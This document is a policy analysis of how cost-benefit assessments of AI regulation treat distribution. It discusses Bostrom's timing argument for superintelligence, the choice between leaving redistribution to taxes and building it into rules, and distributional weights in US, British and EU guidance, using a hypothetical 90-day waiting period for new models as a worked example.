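The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the deaths that happen anyway belong in the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence their yearly chance of dying stays at a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies about 1,400 years. Launching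 at once raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is worth taking. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

A cost-benefit analysis should ask when to launch, because waiting makes AI safer but people die in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives an ideal wait of about eight months for someone with 40 years left to live, about four years for someone with 60 years left, and zero for someone with 10 years left. The old and the ill lose most from delay because they may not live to see the launch. Bostrom adds that poor people also have less to lose from launching, so a planner who gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

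Some considerations favour a later launch. Grandparents care about their grandchildren, who would be safer if they waited, though Bostrom thinks young people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out. People who think that about 70 years is a full life, and that more years add little, would also favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people tire of old age mainly because of its illnesses, which superintelligence might cure.

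The argument leaves out future people by design, and it also sets aside who would get the treatments. It still holds if access is somewhat unequal. With a one-in-ten chance of access, a person's highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. For people with no chance of access, any risk is too high, and many of them would be among the poor whom Bostrom's argument is meant to favour. The assumed 1,400-year lifespan matters just as much. If η for years of life were well above 1, so that the thousandth year added much less value than the fiftieth, the case for speed would be much weaker, but Bostrom uses a low value of 0.26 from health economics. Häggström, who is 58, finds the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

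Bostrom draws no firm policy conclusions from the models and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then, once researchers can test the actual system, pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

### Benefits, precaution and the worst case

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's concrete benefits outweigh its speculative risks. This is a useful check on assessments that could justify any policy by multiplying an invented probability by billions of lives. But in practice, treating a speculative risk as zero means ignoring the interests of the people who bear it. AI's concrete benefits go first to customers who can pay, while the risk falls on everybody, including people who never use AI. The largest benefits, such as a cure for ageing, are no more concrete than extinction, so a consistent sceptic would exclude both and compare next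 year's products with next year's frauds and cyberattacks.

Defenders of precaution presume the opposite. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. A right to life doesn't vary with income or nationality, so this view comes closest to the $107 billion row of the table.

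But people who die while a cure is on hold also have a right to life. Sunstein has long objected that the precautionary principle forbids every option when each carries a risk, including doing nothing. The principle gives a clear answer on AI only if deaths from disease count as a natural background and deaths from AI count as the result of someone's actions. That distinction determines who starts with the right, and it favours the healthy over the sick.

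Sunstein also thinks that for most regulation, governments should not plan for the worst outcome instead of the average one, because doing so means spending heavily on remote dangers and giving up large gains. He makes an exception where officials can't put probabilities on the outcomes, the worst one is extremely bad, and avoiding it does not cost too much. For frontier AI the first two conditions plausibly hold, so the decision depends on the cost. Incident reports and published safety frameworks cost so little that they easily meet the third condition. A ban lasting decades could mean losing cures and growth on a scale that Sunstein treats as a reason for caution about regulating.

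Planning for the worst means treating society as if everyone had the same worst outcome. For a healthy 30-year-old, that outcome is an AI catastrophe. A patient with a year to live already faces death without one, and a long pause in AI development removes the patient's only chance of survival, a small chance of a cure. Officials who adopt a pause to guard against catastrophe are asking that patient to give up this chance for other people's safety. The patient loses more from a ten-year pause than from a 90-day wait.

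## The case for leaving distribution to taxes

Most of what people lose from an AI rule is money, though some losses, such as the death of a patient while a cure is on hold, can't be repaid with money. Governments already have a system for moving money between people, and the strongest defence of unweighted totals relies on it. On this view, agencies should choose the rule with the highest net benefits, and legislators should share out the gains through taxes and transfers.

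### Why a tax beats a more equal rule

Taxing high earners discourages them from earning more, so governments stop redistributing well short of equality. Many legal scholars concluded that other laws should redistribute too, for instance by making rich defendants pay higher damages. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, disagree. People decide how hard to work by what they keep, whether a tax office or a court takes the rest. Suppose high earners pay 30% in tax and a redistributive rule takes another 1% of their income for the poor. They keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. With a 31% tax and an efficient rule, they would also keep 69 cents and work just as hard, without the waste that the redistributive rule causes.

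Their main example is about accidents. Under an efficient rule, accidents and precautions cost everyone $1,000 a year. A second rule sets damages by income, so the poorest people gain $500 and the richest, who earn $100,000, lose $1,000. It also wastes an average of $250 per person, because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Suppose the government returns to the efficient rule and changes taxes to match what each income group gained or lost. The poorest person's benefit rises from $2,000 to $2,500, and the richest person's tax bill rises from $18,000 to $19,000. Everyone is as well off as under the second rule and has the same reason to work, but the government collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000 and can return the extra $250.

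The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a state is deciding how banks must handle complaints about automated refusals. A strict rule would require a human to review every complaint, and banks would pay for this by raising charges on large accounts. A looser rule would require human review only when software can't settle the complaint. The yearly figures below are invented.

| | Customer on $20,000 | Customer on $200,000 | Total |
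|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | +$300 | −$100 | +$200 |
| Looser rule | +$200 | +$200 | +$400 |
| Looser rule, with $200 in tax moved from the richer customer to the poorer | +$400 | $0 | +$400 |

An analyst who weighted the dollars at η = 1 would choose the strict rule over the looser one. But the looser rule with the tax leaves each customer $100 better off than the strict rule does. It also discourages work no more than the strict rule, since someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one gives up $400 in both cases.

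In *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) add that the argument doesn't depend on the existing income tax being well designed. They allow an exception for activities that affect how much people work. Harsher liability for yacht accidents makes leisure less attractive to the rich, which partly offsets the tax's discouragement of work. But this exception has little to do with helping the poor, since the adjustment can just as easily favour the rich, for example if private jets save them time. By that logic, a regulator might go easier on AI that saves working time and harder on AI entertainment, whoever uses them.

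The argument holds only if taxes can reach the people who gain and lose, losses show up in income, and legislators adjust taxes accordingly. Each condition is met for some AI rules but not others.

### Losses that a tax return doesn't show

Taxes and benefits offset part of a lost wage without any new law. Suppose an insurance clerk's pay falls from $50,000 to $35,000 after an AI system takes over the work. If taxes and benefits take 20 cents of each extra dollar, the clerk recovers $3,000, a fifth of the loss. A bigger tax cut for people on $35,000 would help the clerk further, but it would also go to everyone who has always earned that amount. Kaplow and Shavell concede that redistributing by income leaves some people within an income group ahead of others, but answer that legal rules would do no better. That answer seems unconvincing for a rule whose losers are easy to identify, such as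 the staff of a closing call centre.

Harm to health is harder to compensate through taxes. Revesz (2018), in *Regulation and Distribution*, describes a town of 10,000 people near a refinery, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying of cancer from the pollution. About ten will die, but nobody knows which ten, and income tax returns don't record the risk. Some AI harms are similar. If faulty software turns down a mortgage applicant, that person may never learn why, and may earn as much as an applicant it accepted. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for taxing AI but say that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for a tax.

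A defender can reply that an agency choosing an efficient rule already counts these harms, so the rule prevents the ones worth preventing. That is true only if the agency has put a dollar value on them. California's privacy regulator put none on fairer decisions, so its total left out the harm of a wrongful refusal, and the tax system didn't account for it either. Revesz also notes that Kaplow and Shavell themselves accept that an efficient rule may be the wrong choice if its effects are grave and the income tax can't correct them.

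National tax systems don't compensate people abroad who lose out. Kaufman (2022) raises this problem for climate change in *How the Unequal Effects of Climate Change Broke Economists’ Favorite Tool*. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an AI model built in California couldn't count on the US Treasury for compensation, even if the cost-benefit analysis included that loss.

### Whether legislators make the adjustment

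In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow questions whether the compensation is ever paid. Suppose a park costs $1 million to build. A rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one and a poor neighbourhood $500,000, though both would enjoy it equally. The efficient choice is to build only in the rich neighbourhood. Liscow calls such policies "rich-biased" because people with higher incomes get more from them.

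Other efficient policies are neutral. If pollution forces a laundry to buy a $10,000 air purifier, its owner would pay up to $10,000 to prevent the pollution, whether the owner is rich or poor. A rule that cuts business losses from AI-assisted fraud is also neutral, but one that protects privacy or people's time is probably rich-biased. Liscow thinks the effects of neutral rules may even out over many decisions, as the averaging defence holds, but that the effects of rich-biased rules won't.

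Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that this ignores who pays. If the rich neighbourhood pays the whole $1 million, it comes out $1 million ahead and the poor one loses nothing. If the city splits the bill equally, the poor neighbourhood pays $500,000 for a park on the other side of town. Shaviro (2019), discussing a paper by Liscow, gives an example in which an efficient policy with a side payment of $26 or $62 leaves both rich and poor better off than an inefficient one. Both replies depend on someone actually charging the rich neighbourhood or making the side payment.

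There isn't much evidence on whether legislators do. Hemel, in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, reviews it:

- When Congress made US states expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, the states took back about 40 cents of each extra dollar by cutting other welfare spending.
- When courts ordered states to give more money to poor school districts, one study found that cuts elsewhere offset about a third of it. Liscow's own study found no offset and a rise in state taxes, mostly income taxes.
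- Branko Milanović found that in 24 countries, taxes and benefits redistributed more when inequality rose.

The first two kinds of study measure how much governments take back help for the poor. To support the defence, a study would need to show that people hurt by a policy later receive help. Milanović's result comes closest to showing this, but only for whole countries over many years.

David Weisbach of the University of Chicago, who defends a division of labour between agencies and the tax system, answers that nobody should expect tax law to respond to each rule separately and immediately. It may instead adjust over time to the overall distribution, in which case these studies would miss the effect. His argument is plausible, and the division also has a good practical basis, because an AI regulator that favoured poor households in its rules would not know what the energy and housing regulators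 were doing for the same people. But a tax response that took ten years would do little to help a 58-year-old clerk.

Hemel points out that an analysis with full distributional weights makes the opposite and equally extreme assumption that taxes don't respond at all. One compromise is to assume that later tax and spending changes will offset 40% of a rule's effect on each group, as in the Medicaid study, and to weight only the remaining 60%.

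Revesz argues that political gridlock makes compensation by Congress even less likely. Meanwhile, the groups that lose have learned to fight back. The plight of workers who stood to lose their jobs helped defeat the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, and in 2016 Washington State's voters rejected a carbon tax after environmental justice groups objected that its revenue wouldn't go to the communities that pollution had harmed most. But gridlock is a weaker objection for taxes than for most laws because, as Faivre and Cen note, Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

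The premise is also stronger for the frontier AI laws that states have passed. The legislatures that wrote those laws also control state taxes, so they could adjust both in the same session, which a federal agency can't do. But they would have difficulty taxing most of a developer's shareholders, who live in other states.

### A rule that passes the test and shrinks the economy

The traditional test also ignores a cost of redistribution. In Hemel's example, one person earns $100,000, another earns nothing, and a 40% income tax funds a $20,000 payment to each. A new rule costs the first person $9 and gives the second $11, so it passes the test by $2. But because the rule costs people more as they earn more, it works like an extra income tax of 0.02%. The first person works slightly less and earns $10 less. The extra free time makes up for the lost take-home pay, but the government collects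 $4 less in tax. Society ends up $2 poorer, so passing the test does not show that a rule increases wealth.

If the second person compensated the first, the incentive to work would return to what it was and the $2 gain would be real. The test therefore measures wealth accurately when taxes undo the redistribution, but can be wrong when they don't. Weighted analysis also overstates the rule's benefit if it leaves out the lost revenue. With η = 1.4, the benefit is equivalent to giving the poorer person about $9.70 before subtracting that revenue and about $7.40 after. Hemel concludes that analysts should count both the benefits and the costs of redistribution or ignore both.

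AI rules may not discourage work in general. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains that a rule discourages earning only if earning more changes what a person gets from it. A rule requiring more legroom on aircraft would benefit tall people, who earn more on average, but it wouldn't discourage earning, because earning more doesn't make anyone taller. In the hypothetical 90-day waiting period for new models, developers' owners and staff lose $6,000 each, while a surgeon with the same income and no shares loses nothing. The rule therefore discourages people from investing in AI companies or working for them more than it discourages earning in general. An income tax can't reproduce this effect, because it would also tax the surgeon.

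### Taxing the gains from AI

If a government repealed the waiting period, compensating the losers in full would cost $8 billion a year. Even if the $6 billion that developers' owners and staff gain were all company profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise less than $1.3 billion. A tax on AI companies alone couldn't cover the compensation, because even taking all $6 billion would leave a gap of $2 billion. That is $40 for each of the 50 million users, or half of what each of them gains.

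A second difficulty is timing. The clerk's loss shows up in the next pay cheque, while an AI company's gains may appear for years only as a higher share price. Income tax doesn't apply to that gain until someone sells the shares, and the company may meanwhile spend its revenue on more computing and report little taxable profit. Payroll and income taxes also raise less if pay falls. Faivre and Cen describe several proposals that would address part of this problem. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, and OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's idea of a fund that would share out the gains from owning AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have considered taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units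 of text that models process.

By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a tax on tokens is a worse way to redistribute than a general income tax, because it makes people use less AI even where it is worth its cost. It is still usually better than an inefficient safety rule that redistributes the same amount. This ranking depends on the income tax reaching the income. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* lists tax avoidance and regulated activities that generate income among the conditions under which the best legal rule may not be the efficient one, and both plausibly apply to frontier AI. Faivre and Cen warn that companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes or pass a tax on to customers.

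### Where the defence holds

The case for leaving distribution to taxes is strongest when costs are modest and spread over many taxpayers. California's rules on automated decisions cost a little more than $1 a year per resident. If that cost falls somewhat harder on poorer people, an ordinary change to tax credits could compensate them, and estimating distributional weights would hardly be worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to rules that mainly prevent business losses.

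Even then, the defence depends on agencies reporting more about distribution than they usually do. Kaplow and Shavell say that people who set tax policy need to know about any significant distributive effects of other laws. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analysis*, a review of several federal analyses, found that agencies provide little of that information. They often describe who gets the health benefits without saying who bears the costs, which leaves legislators without the information they need to offset those losses.

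The defence is weakest for large losses that fall on a few people. Raskolnikov, in *Distributional Arguments, in Reverse*, uses research on trade and immigration to question both the view that only taxes should redistribute and the older objection to helping people whom reforms harm. Revesz proposes a permanent body in the executive branch to help groups that a rule hits hard, such as a town that loses many of its jobs. Aagaard (2025), in *Compensating Regulatory Losers*, argues that debates about compensation focus on the burden of complying with rules and ignore injuries from activities that governments leave unregulated. On that view, people who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam in a state with no rule against it have as much claim to compensation as a company that must pay for an audit.

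## Distributional weights in official guidance

Legislators can use taxes to offset a rule's effects on different groups only if they know who gained and who lost. Whether an agency estimates this depends largely on its government's instructions to analysts. For 15 months, the US instructions also let agencies weight gains and losses according to whom they affected when calculating a rule's total net benefit.

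### How a weight works

A distributional weight makes a dollar count for more or less according to the income of the person who gains or loses it. The usual formula is

w = (y / m)^(−η)

Here y is the income of a person or group, m is a reference income, usually the national median, and η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The table uses a median household income of $75,000. The US weights come from *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* (Viscusi, 2024). The other column applies the British value of η to the same incomes.

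| Household income | Weight at η = 1.3 (Britain) | Weight at η = 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| $50,000 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| $75,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

The analyst multiplies each group's gain or loss by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a rule saves $100 for a household with an income of $25,000 and costs $200 for a household with an income of $200,000. The unweighted total is −$100. With the US weights, the gain counts as $466 and the loss as $51, so the weighted total is +$415, measured in dollars to a household with the median income.

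### The US guidance from 2003 to 2025

Executive Order 12866 includes "distributive impacts" and equity in the net benefits that agencies should maximise. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, encourages agencies to describe important distributional effects and to quantify them where they can. It covers the subject briefly and does not mention distributional weights.

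The November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 introduced distributional weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the budget office recommended η = 1.4, saying the value came from the most up-to-date and comprehensive survey of the research. A footnote let agencies choose another value that better suited a particular rule. Weighting was optional, and an agency that used weights still had to publish the ordinary total. It could present the weighted total as its main estimate, unless the ordinary one was more informative about people's welfare.

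The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to ordinary final rules only from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the budget office to withdraw the revision, and the office restored the 2003 text in February. The Commerce Department had proposed its reporting rule for frontier developers while the revision was in effect, but it estimated the burden only in hours, so it had no dollar figures to weight.

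### The first weighted analysis

The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules, was for a December 2024 proposal by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that companies test cosmetics containing talc for asbestos, which causes cancer. FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products* put the cost at about $3.5 million a year. The only benefit given a dollar value was $60,000 a year from fewer recalls, because the agency had no data to estimate how many cancers the tests would prevent.

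An appendix, which draws on a working paper by Daniel Acland and Steven Raphael, applied weights in four steps:

1. The economists assumed that consumers bear higher prices in proportion to how much of the product they buy. Records of household purchases gave them the amounts.
2. They multiplied each household's purchases by its weight, added up the results and divided by total purchases. The answer was 2.42, so a dollar of cost to these consumers counts as $2.42. The actual price rise cancels out of the calculation, so they did not need to know it.
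3. They did the same for the owners of the companies and got 1.03. Households that own shares have a weight of only 0.45. But non-profit organisations hold about 38% of shares, and the economists assumed that everyone in the country benefits equally from what non-profits do, which gives that part a weight of 2.04.
4. They estimated that consumers would pay 73% of the cost and companies 27%. They counted only the 69% of companies with US owners, and arrived at a weight of 1.96 for the whole cost.

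The health benefits kept a weight of 1. Agencies use the same value of life for rich and poor people, and the 2023 guidance allowed them to treat that value as already weighted.

Weighting therefore made the rule look worse. The FDA had calculated that, at a 7% discount rate, the tests would need to prevent about 6.5 asbestos exposures a year that lead to mesothelioma, a cancer, to be worth their cost. Doubling the weight on costs roughly doubles that number, to about 13. The agency did not do this last calculation, and it called the exercise hypothetical because its economists did not have access to the purchase data. A later Equitable Growth report by Acland put the weight on consumers' benefits at 1.4, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

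The most questionable step is the assumption about non-profits. If their activities mainly benefited people on high incomes, the weight on companies' costs would fall well below 1. That would barely change the final result here, because consumers pay most of the cost, but it would change it more for a rule whose cost stays with shareholders. The FDA withdrew the whole proposal in November 2025, saying that comments it had received needed more study, according to its *Talc* page.

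### Weights in Britain and the European Union

When the US budget office introduced weights, it noted that Britain had used them "for two decades". The British Treasury has encouraged weights since 2003 in the *Green Book*, its manual for appraising policy, and expects analysts to justify leaving them out. The 2022 edition recommends η = 1.3. Under the Equality Act 2010, British officials must also consider how a policy affects groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability.

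The European Commission has taken a more cautious approach. The 2015 edition of its *Better Regulation Guidelines* makes the overall total the main result and keeps distributional effects separate. Under the guidelines, analysts should assess those effects in proportion to their importance. The Commission has not set a value for η.

*How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examines what analysts did with this guidance in 907 assessments from 2016 to 2020.

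| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| With any analysis of effects on particular groups of people | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| With net benefits for a group | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| With distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The researchers found the British and European cases by searching for the words "distributional" and "equality", so they may have missed a few. They also left out tax and spending decisions, for which the British Treasury may use weights more often. Even so, five out of 489 is very few, given that another government cited Britain as its model.

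One department wrote all five British assessments. Two covered subsidies for energy bills, two covered rises in the minimum wage and one covered a scheme to make homes more energy-efficient. In one of the energy-bill assessments, the department gave the poorest tenth of households a weight of 5.3 and the richest tenth 0.3, but did not analyse who would pay for the subsidy. In 2020 it estimated that a higher minimum wage would cost employers £1.7 billion and give workers a weighted benefit of £2 billion, but it did not weight the employers' costs.

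Weighting only the recipients is a mistake because it would make a payment from one poor person to another look like a gain. The recipient's pound would count as several pounds and the payer's as one. The fifth assessment did not state its weights. British experience therefore offers little guidance for a safety rule, whose main purpose is not to move money.

### Whose view of welfare the weights express

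Viscusi argues that the 2023 weights reflected the views of President Biden's budget office rather than society's. Biden had promised not to raise income taxes on households with incomes below $400,000, but the formula assigns a weight of less than 0.1 to a dollar received by a household with an income of $400,000. Viscusi asks why an administration that believed this would not tax such households far more heavily. Under the formula, taking a dollar from a household with an income of $1 million would be worthwhile if it gave a median household three cents.

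The tax pledge is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that valued a rich household's dollar at ten cents might still keep taxes down to avoid discouraging work. But the pledge suggests that officials did not apply η = 1.4 consistently, and few voters can have known about a formula in a budget office footnote. Voters never approved the ordinary total either, although it gives extra weight to the welfare of richer people.

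A second argument is that the weights can justify wasteful spending. If each household owns a house worth one year's income, protecting a $25,000 house from a flood counts as a benefit of $116,400 under the weights, and protecting a $1 million house counts as $27,000. Viscusi argues that spending $116,400 to save the cheaper house makes little sense, because the government could instead pay its owner $70,700 and leave both the owner and whoever bears the cost $45,700 better off than if the house were saved.

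The same applies to AI-assisted fraud. Under the formula, a rule could cost median households up to $4,656 to prevent a household with an income of $25,000 from losing $1,000 to a voice-cloning scam. Refunding the $1,000 would be much cheaper. This is a smaller-scale version of the argument for leaving distribution to taxes, and like that argument, it holds only if someone makes the payment. It also applies only to losses that money can replace.

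Dudley objects that weights hide a value judgement in an estimate that officials take to be neutral. A struggling family may also want cash for food and shoes more than it wants cleaner air, so a weight on its dollars does not measure how much it values what the rule provides. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for the budget office, proposes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that analysts publish the ordinary total and a separate breakdown of who gains and who pays, as US analysts do for tax policy, and leave the weighing to elected officials. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the field's professional association, signed a letter opposing the weights but supporting more analysis of distribution.

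Much of this criticism is about presentation, and the 2023 revision partly addressed it by also requiring the unweighted total, so officials can see how much the weights change the result. The remaining risk is that an agency will put the weighted total in its headline when the two differ.

Critics were right that the weights would not last. At a 2023 conference, Viscusi predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would remove them. A justification that depends on weights is fragile for a rule that the next president can repeal, because the new administration can turn a net benefit into a net cost by changing the weights, without any new evidence about the rule.

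### When a few households decide the result

At very low incomes, the weights become so large that a few households can outweigh everyone else. Equitable Growth calls this the "tyranny of the poor" and warns that it could discredit weighting altogether.

The result can also depend on how detailed the income data are. In a hypothetical example, a rule gives $100 to a household with an income of $75,000 and costs two poorer households $10 each. One of the poorer households has an income of $5,000 and the other $45,000, so their average income is $25,000.

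| Method, with η = 1.4 | Loss to the two poorer households | Gain to the median household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $20 | $100 | +$80 |
| One weight, based on their average income | $93 | $100 | +$7 |
| A separate weight for each household | $464 | $100 | −$364 |
| Separate weights, none above 5 | $70 | $100 | +$30 |

An analyst with only averages for broad income groups would approve the rule, but one with data on each household would reject it. The household on $5,000 accounts for 96% of the weighted loss in the third row.

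Some people would accept that result, since $10 matters a great deal to someone living on $5,000 a year, but few households live on so little. If this household also gets $10,000 in government benefits, its weight falls from 44 to 9.5. Other households have a low income for one year but plenty of savings, and an AI start-up founder who takes no salary would be counted among the poorest people in the country. Equitable Growth recommends using income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, and notes that spending would in principle be a better measure than income.

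A cap, such as the limit of 5 that Equitable Growth proposes, also reduces the problem, but the result then depends on the cap. Equitable Growth considers it most important that analysts agree on a set of limits so that they can compare their results.

### Whether agencies can do the work

To apply weights, an agency needs to know who gains from a rule and, as Cordes points out, who bears its costs. That information is often missing. Fraas and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, also see problems with models and data, and propose that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of rules.

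*Practical issues in conducting distributional weighting in benefit‐cost analysis* (Acland and Greenberg, 2025) applies distributional weights to a range of real policies. Equitable Growth describes how an analyst can do this without records of the people affected. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, Acland used a large census survey to build a stand-in sample of people whose occupation, industry and state exposed them to high temperatures. ChatGPT wrote the code to download several thousand weather files, with a few hours of back and forth.

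The weights raised that rule's benefit-cost ratio only from 1.18 to 1.29. Workers exposed to heat were not especially poor, and the people who would bear the cost were not especially rich.

The second case was a rule to raise the pay of teachers in Head Start, the federal preschool programme for low-income families. Acland expected the teachers' weight to be well above 1, but it was 0.71 because many of them live with someone who earns much more. The weight for taxpayers, who bear the cost, was 0.51. Equitable Growth reports that weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs from 0.62 to 1.02, but multiplying its published totals by these weights gives only 0.87. Families with children in the programme had a weight above 4, so a benefit to them of about $29 million would close the remaining gap.

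These results count against the suspicion that weights are a device for approving more regulation, since the talc rule did worse with them and the heat rule hardly changed. They come from an advocate of weighting, but the FDA published the talc figures itself. They are also a reason to collect the data even if nobody applies a weight. An expert guessed wrong about who preschool teachers live with, and an agency's guess about who pays for AI subscriptions could easily be as bad. For workers, an agency could adapt the heat rule's method by replacing exposure to heat with exposure to AI. Data on subscribers would be harder to get because it is in developers' billing records.

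### Limits that count only costs

Executive Order 14192, which ended the weights, also created a budget for regulation. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. It also required the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero. Neither requirement takes the benefits of rules into account.

The regulatory budget in effect gives every dollar of cost a weight of 1 and every dollar of benefit a weight of 0. The hypothetical 90-day waiting period for new models would cost developers and users $10 billion a year and benefit workers and people exposed to fraud by $8 billion. To adopt it, an agency would have to find $10 billion of savings elsewhere, and that requirement would be the same if the benefits were $80 billion.

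The offsetting repeals also create losers. Suppose a new AI rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm. To offset this cost, the agency repeals ten old rules that together cost $100 million. If those rules prevented $250 million of harm, the public gains $50 million. If they prevented $400 million, it loses $100 million. The budget shows no change in cost in either case. The people who lose protection may also have nothing to do with AI.

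One reason for such a limit is that companies can often document what they spend, while agencies can inflate benefits, as California's $282 billion estimate for its privacy rules illustrates. Another is that the total burden can keep growing even if each rule passes its own test. But a budget designed to address these problems would still rank rules by what they achieve per dollar of cost and repeal those that achieve least, which a ten-for-one count doesn't require. The ordinary analysis under Executive Order 12866 remains in force, so a new rule has to pass both tests and can fail the budget despite large net benefits. The European Commission has a milder version, "one in, one out", under which it offsets new burdens by removing others in the same policy area.

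### What an assessment of an AI rule would need

| Guidance | What it would mean for an assessment of a 90-day waiting period |
|---|---|
| US Circular A-4, 2003 text, in force | The ordinary total, and a separate description of important effects on different groups, with numbers where possible |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 text, withdrawn | The ordinary total, and a weighted one at η = 1.4 if the agency chose to add it |
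| US Executive Order 14192 | The rule's cost, and savings from at least ten repeals to offset it |
| British *Green Book* and Equality Act | Weights at η = 1.3 or a reason for leaving them out, and attention to effects by race, sex, age and disability |
| European Commission guidelines, 2015 edition | The overall total, and a separate account of distributional effects in proportion to their importance |

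This guidance does not bind the state legislatures that wrote the frontier AI laws. A federal agency would have to follow the guidance in both the first and third rows. It could satisfy the 2003 text with a paragraph saying that workers and people exposed to fraud would gain while developers and users would lose. But to find the offsetting savings, it would need a full accounting of the $10 billion cost.

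## How an assessment can show its distributive choices

An analyst who wanted to write more than a paragraph on who gains and who loses could do so mostly by reworking figures already in the assessment. The hypothetical 90-day waiting period for new AI models is a convenient test, because its costs exceed its benefits by $2 billion a year when every dollar counts equally.

### The waiting period with its weights in view

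The weights below use η = 1.4 and a reference income of $60,000.

| Group | Average income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of frontier developers | $400,000 | −$6.0 billion | 0.07 | −$0.4 billion |
| Business and professional users | $100,000 | −$4.0 billion | 0.49 | −$2.0 billion |
| Workers at risk of displacement | $40,000 | +$3.0 billion | 1.76 | +$5.3 billion |
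| People exposed to AI-enabled fraud and attacks | $30,000 | +$5.0 billion | 2.64 | +$13.2 billion |
| **Total** | | **−$2.0 billion** | | **+$16.1 billion** |

The rule now passes by about $16 billion, measured in dollars to someone with an income of $60,000. The total would be $6 billion with a reference income of $30,000 and $22 billion with $75,000. The choice of reference income changes the size of a weighted total but not its sign, so the size means little by itself, and nobody should compare it with a budget.

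Weights can count for or against an AI rule, depending on who is in each group. Suppose the users who lose have incomes of $30,000 and rely on AI for legal or medical advice they couldn't otherwise afford, while the people protected from fraud have incomes of $100,000. The unweighted total is still −$2 billion. But the users' loss now counts as $10.6 billion and the gain from less fraud as $2.4 billion, so the weighted total is about −$3.2 billion.

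### Groups, ranges and a break-even η

A table of effects by group is the starting point for the rest of the assessment, and it would be worth publishing even if nobody weighted the effects. But it hides differences within each group, such as between the few workers who would keep a job and the millions who would notice no effect.

Using the midpoint of an income bracket also makes the weight slightly too low, because the weight rises faster below the midpoint than it falls above it. Equitable Growth suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of the bracket, then averaging that result with the midpoint weight. For a bracket from $20,000 to $40,000, this raises the weight from 2.64 to 2.92. If incomes are spread evenly across the bracket, the exact average weight is 2.82.

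Showing the total at several values of η lets readers apply their own view of how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. The current edition of the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* requires analysts who use weights to print the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, go further and argue that analysts should offer several sets of weights and leave the choice to policymakers.

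| η | Total with the original groups | Total with poorer users and richer people protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 0.5 | +$5.3 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 1 | +$11.2 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| 1.4 | +$16.1 billion | −$3.2 billion |
| 2 | +$25.2 billion | −$7.6 billion |

With the original groups, the sign changes at a break-even η of about 0.12. At that value, doubling someone's income makes an extra dollar worth only 8% less to them. The usual estimates of η are far higher, so an official who wants to reject the waiting period can't plausibly do so by disputing η. They have to argue that the dollar figures are wrong, or that the tax system should handle distribution. With the altered groups there is no break-even η, because the rule fails at every value.

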